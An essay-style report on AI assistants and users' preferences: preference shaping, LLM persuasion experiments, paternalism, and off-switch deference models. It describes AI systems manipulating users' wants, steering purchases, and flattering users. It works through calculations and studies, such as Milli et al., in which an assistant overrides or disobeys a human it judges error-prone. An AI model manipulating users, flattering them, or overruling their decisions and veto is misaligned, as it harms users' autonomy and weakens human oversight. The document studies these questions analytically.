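| Constrained real-time | Those the user has that evening, which the assistant may not alter | Leave alone | May allow hardly any action |
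| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Leave alone (6 against 2) | Still rewards some influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designers treat as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have, none of which may rate the plan worse than inaction | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |

The five objectives that protect the reader would also stop the teacher. Siding with people's original preferences doesn't always protect them, either. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

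Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble the objectives most likely to encourage shaping. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles the real-time objective. RLHF resembles the final one, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. This timing can also reward flattery.

In the off-switch game, the assistant defers because it is uncertain what the human wants. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows the person's preferences and exactly how they would change, but the problem of which preferences should count remains, so learning more about the user will not solve it. Russell's definition of preferences as rankings of complete futures helps a little, because the user can then object to becoming a devoted viewer as well as to watching videos tonight. But the altered user would rank complete futures differently.

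Designers would find it hard to forbid AI assistants from shaping users' preferences, because even a clarifying question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather evidence that people often form preferences while choosing. After a choice, people tend to value the chosen option more, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. They also view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the odds are identical. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers govern how preferences develop, so that people endorse the results on reflection and are safe from manipulation. These standards are sensible, but a company that profits from its users' habits is poorly placed to apply them.

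Galbraith's example of the doctor suggests a partial answer. Once the user loves the feed, an assistant that dismisses this as not a real want repeats the insult that Lerner resented in his teacher. But when the assistant decides whether to bring about the change, it should give no weight to the 10 that the change would create, just as full beds do not count in favour of running people over. People could still ask for help acquiring a taste for opera, because their original preferences would favour the change. The rule works badly, though, for children and for anyone who could not have known what they were missing.

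### How far one system can move a person

Hayek's reply to Galbraith assumed that no producer can determine what a person wants. A personal AI assistant might have more influence than an advertiser, since it can talk to someone privately for years and choose which rival offers they see. Recent experiments give some idea of how much a language model can influence someone in a single conversation.

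Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point, but the models had only a few facts about each person, far fewer than an assistant would learn in a year of use. For GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

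The next experiments matched models against skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. When limited to human typing speeds and message lengths, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

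These experiments measured opinions about policy, which can change while a person's wants stay the same. Somebody who wants safer streets may start to support a policy after hearing that it reduces crime. They want the same outcome as before but have a new belief about how to reach it. If the claim about crime was false, the model has deceived them without giving them a new want.

Hackenburg and Wagner's team also measured behaviour, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average gift by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The effect looks more like a temporary influence than a lasting change in what people want.

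Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) come closer to Galbraith's question in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of readers chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the figure was 61.2 per cent. Adding a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels brought it down to 55.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant drop. Readers were randomly assigned to each version, so the persuasion must have caused the increase from 26.8 to 61.2 per cent. Total advertising and spending figures could never establish such an effect.

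Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups, so the chatbot redirected demand without detectably increasing it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by about 1 point in the search group. The chatbot may have made people want the sponsored books. Or many books may have suited them about equally well, and the chatbot only influenced which one they picked, which would fit with most people preferring a dollar.

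None of these systems could determine what people want, so Hayek's condition for agreeing with Galbraith does not hold yet. But his reason for confidence is now weaker. In the book experiment, a single chatbot selected and described the books, with no rival seller in the conversation. When it tried to persuade people without warning them, fewer than one in four noticed any bias. The experiments also do not show whether the effects build up over many conversations.

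Competition may not stop a firm from changing what its customers want, even though people can switch assistants and still have other influences, such as friends and newspapers. Firms lose customers by displeasing them, but a firm that has changed its customers' wants may please them very well. The user who now values the feed at 10 has no reason to switch to a rival. Removing the profit motive would not solve the problem either. An advertiser creates wants to sell goods, but an assistant that tries to maximize its user's total satisfaction has a reason to create any want that is easy to satisfy, even if it has nothing to sell.

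## Whether to defer to people who choose badly

People can choose badly even when no advertiser or anyone else has shaped their wants. Someone who means to save for old age may spend the money instead. Paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good, is easiest to defend in cases like this, where people fail by their own standards.

### Merit goods and nudges

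In the 1950s the economist Richard Musgrave introduced the term "merit good" for something people ought to have because it would benefit them, whether or not they would pay for it. Governments often treat schooling and health care this way, and treat tobacco and gambling as the opposite. People who have never had an education cannot judge what it would do for them, so compulsory schooling may help consumer sovereignty work by making people better able to choose later. But this argument applies only to goods that improve people's judgement, so it would not justify giving a competent adult a food parcel instead of cash.

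Lester Thurow argued in 1974 that some consumers, such as children and drug addicts, are not competent to know what is good for them. He also thought that a society that gives every adult one vote could give everybody an equal right to life-saving medical care, regardless of how they would have spent the money. Of these two arguments, only the one about competence gives an AI assistant a reason to override its user, because the other concerns what people owe one another. Few people would dispute the competence argument for a toddler, but ordinary adults make predictable mistakes too, and it is hard to say where the argument should stop applying.

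John Stuart Mill thought we may override a person's choice for his own good only in narrow cases, because even the most ordinary man knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let us pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought we should warn him and let him decide.

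Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler extended this kind of exception to many more cases. Their "libertarian paternalism" tries to steer people towards the choices they would make with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of self-control", without removing any options. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension but let them opt out. Qizilbash (2021), in *Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics*, objects that no human being has preferences of this kind, so it is hard to check whether a nudge has served them. An AI assistant that corrected its users' mistakes would face the same difficulty.

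The economist Robert Sugden accepts the evidence that people choose inconsistently, and he does not assume that they have stable preferences underneath their inconsistent ones. Suppose a customer in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. A libertarian paternalist would ask which dessert she would choose if she were fully rational. Sugden, as Qizilbash reports, instead values her opportunity to satisfy any preferences she might come to have. By that measure, she is better off if she can buy either dessert, whichever she takes. Sugden also addresses his recommendations to the individuals concerned, who can accept or reject them, rather than to a planner who would act on their behalf.

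This is a strong defence of consumer sovereignty because it holds even if people's preferences are inconsistent. It works less well for a gambler who asks a casino to bar him. The ban takes away his opportunity to gamble, but being able to arrange a ban is also an opportunity. If he later begs to be let in, the casino has to decide which of his choices to respect, and the principle that more opportunity is better does not settle which.

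### Do other people choose better?

Sunstein considers it largely an empirical question whether people judge their own welfare better than officials do. Plenty of evidence shows that people choose imperfectly. For example, people who pick snacks for three weeks at once choose a more varied set than people who pick one each week, because they mispredict what they will want. But such evidence does not show that anyone else would choose better for them.

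Waldfogel (2004), in *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?*, compared how much people valued holiday gifts and their own purchases. In January 2002, 202 students at three American universities listed 1,044 gifts they had received and 538 things they had recently bought for themselves. For each item they gave the price, estimating it for gifts, and the least money they would accept to part with the item if they could not replace it. They were told to ignore sentimental value. On average, they valued their own purchases about 18 per cent more per dollar spent than their gifts.

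The gap was smaller at the median, at 4 per cent, and when Waldfogel compared the gifts each person received with their own purchases of the same kind of item, at 11.6 per cent. Some of the gap may also reflect the extra value people place on things they chose themselves. Neither gifts from partners nor gifts from grandparents did significantly worse than the students' own purchases. So the study supports letting people choose familiar goods for themselves, but mainly because most givers know too little about the recipient. An assistant that had read someone's messages for years might know as much as a partner does.

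*Testing Paternalism* (Cunha, 2012) examined a larger experiment with poorer people. Mexico's food assistance programme randomly assigned 208 poor rural villages to receive a monthly box of food, 150 pesos a month in cash, or nothing. The box contained staples such as beans, rice and fortified milk powder. It cost the government about 150 pesos wholesale but was worth about 205 at local prices, so Cunha adjusted for the difference when comparing what households consumed.

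After the adjustment, the effects of food and cash on total food consumption did not differ detectably. Households spent very little of the cash on alcohol, tobacco or junk food, and most of it on nutritious food such as fruit and vegetables. Children in the villages that received food consumed more iron and zinc, probably because of the milk powder. But after about a year of aid, the two groups of children differed little in height, weight, sickness or anaemia, even though the box was worth more than the cash. The food also cost at least 18 per cent more to administer.

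These results count against paternalism where it might seem most natural, among poor families, many of whose children were malnourished. The purchases studied were everyday ones whose effects people see quickly. Pensions and loans are harder cases for deference, because people make such decisions rarely and may not discover a mistake for decades.

### The off switch with a fallible human

The off-switch example, with its 0.7 chance of +10 and 0.3 chance of −10, assumed a human who never made mistakes. Suppose instead that the human decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then has two possible results that matter:

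- The action is good and the human allows it, which contributes 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 = 7 − 7e.
- The action is bad and the human allows it by mistake, which contributes 0.3 × e × (−10) = −3e.

The total is 7 − 10e. Acting at once still yields 4, so the assistant should wait only if e is below 0.3. More generally, if the assistant thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least 0.5, the limit on e is 1 − p, which is the probability that the assistant would be wrong if it acted alone. With equal gains and losses, the assistant therefore defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does.

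Consider a human who is wrong one time in ten:

| Assistant's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | Act |

The human is equally reliable in every row, but loses the final say as the assistant becomes more confident. At 95 per cent confidence, the assistant would defer only to someone who is wrong less than one time in twenty.

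An assistant will defer to people who make more mistakes when a bad action would do more harm. If a bad action were worth −100 instead of −10, an assistant that was 95 per cent confident would wait for anybody who was wrong less than about 34 per cent of the time. Designers therefore have good reason to keep human approval for dangerous actions, even when the humans are fallible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. In this model too, the assistant has less incentive to wait as the human's choices become more random. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler could not recognise a fault.

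Hutt's argument from liberty, by contrast, does not depend on e or p, so his conclusion would hold even if a machine could choose better for people. Sugden's argument has the same advantage, because taking away somebody's veto removes an opportunity no matter how confident the assistant is. A designer who wants a competent adult's veto to last has to protect it for reasons like these, because the expected payoff alone will not protect it.

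### When the assistant should obey

The calculation assumes that the assistant's confidence is justified. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when it is not. In their model, a human gives a robot an order in every round. The robot can obey, or it can estimate what the human wants from all the orders so far and act on that estimate. They proved that if the human is not perfectly rational, a robot with an accurate model of the human can do better than one that always obeys. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. The more erratic the human was, the more the robot eventually gained from overruling them, but the longer it took to learn what they wanted.

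The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a robot chooses lunches by price and taste, and cannot represent a nut allergy. It may treat each refusal of a cheap, tasty dish with nuts as a mistake and serve it anyway. In the simulations, robots missing such features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still did better than one that always obeyed.

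Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem. A robot that uses one common method of estimation should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because a single order is easy to explain. The robot can therefore obey for a trial period, such as ten rounds, and check how often its estimate from a single order would have led it to follow that order. If the rate is not close to 100%, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now. This advice is sensible while the models are poor, but it justifies deference only temporarily.

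Behaviour alone also cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make. If a man orders cake every day, he may prefer cake and choose well, or prefer fruit and choose badly. He could even be trying, successfully, to make himself as unhappy as possible. In general, somebody who always picks the option with the highest payoff behaves exactly like somebody with the opposite payoffs who always picks the lowest. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because absurd explanations can be as simple as the sensible one.

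The off-switch example shows why the assumed error rate matters. Suppose the assistant is 70 per cent sure that an action is good, and the human blocks it. If the assistant assumes that people are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the block should raise its probability that the action is bad from 30 to 79 per cent. If it assumes that they are wrong 40 per cent of the time, the same block should raise that probability to only 39 per cent, and the assistant should conclude that the human has probably made a mistake.

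People recognise one another's mistakes using shared assumptions about what humans are like and what others say they regret. An assistant could use the same evidence, but it would still need assumptions about when to believe it. Whoever supplies those assumptions partly decides which choices count as mistakes, so a designer can be paternalistic without writing a rule that tells the assistant to override people.

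### When people prefer flattery

Chatbot users sometimes approve of answers that may serve them badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and that the update had looked good in trials with a small number of users.

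Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Some participants may have been right, and the experiments measured their intentions rather than what happened to their relationships. Still, this is good evidence that people can give high ratings to advice that makes their judgement worse.

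The finding is a problem for a market defence of chatbots, because a firm that flatters its customers may keep more of them. An assistance game partly addresses this, because the assistant treats a thumbs-up only as evidence of what the user wants and can discount it if it knows that people enjoy flattery. But to do so it must assume that approval of flattery is a mistake rather than a preference, and some people may want to be comforted.

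The human's error rate need not be fixed, since flattery can also raise it. Suppose that long use of an agreeable assistant raises somebody's error rate from 10 to 35 per cent. This exceeds the limit of 30 per cent in the original example, so the assistant should stop deferring to them. The assistant would then have a reason to overrule the person because of damage it had helped to cause. This is like preference shaping, except that it affects people's judgement rather than what they want.

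### Rules for a good assistant

Some critics conclude that preferences are the wrong foundation altogether. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems, which select what people see online, has no coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related. Researchers describe these systems as good for users because they satisfy users' preferences, but it is unclear whether the systems have information about the preferences that matter for welfare. The argument also applies to any assistant that learns mainly from choices. It does less damage to Russell's definition of preferences, which already separates them from choices, but that definition gives designers no method for finding them.

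In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and may have no settled ranking of some options. Someone choosing between two careers might not prefer either, and might not regard them as equally good, so an assistant that insisted on a ranking would be making one up. They also argue that better information does not always help, because people's values can change without becoming better informed.

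Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each AI system with norms suited to its social role. In their view, a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants and help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It would respect the person's values, which may conflict with an immediate request, and it might refuse to harm others. They point out that existing training already works partly like this, because human raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it. Preferences would still matter as evidence about how to help.

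A role can also protect deference in a way that the off-switch calculation cannot, because the duty to defer doesn't depend on how confident the adviser is. A solicitor who thinks a client should accept a settlement can say so forcefully, but the decision still belongs to the client. An assistant that followed such a rule would give its user's decisions something like the standing Hutt wanted, but it would sometimes let people make mistakes it could have prevented.

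AI companies have begun to write rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, while giving weight to their long-term wellbeing. If somebody wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. They also forbid flattery. Both documents are close to Mill's advice about the risky bridge, but Anthropic's leaves more to the model's judgement because it asks the model to weigh welfare against autonomy, while OpenAI's more simply tells it to warn the user and then defer.

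Somebody has to choose the role-based norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and propose that everyone affected should negotiate them. They argue that people will agree on a few standards for an assistant more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. If no agreement exists, designers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, but they would have to guess what those norms are, much as a libertarian paternalist guesses what people would choose if they were fully rational.

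In practice, the companies decide on the final text. Users who dislike the rules can switch to another assistant, which restores some consumer sovereignty, but they can choose only among the rules that companies offer. If Cheng and colleagues are right, many of those users may prefer the assistant that flatters them.
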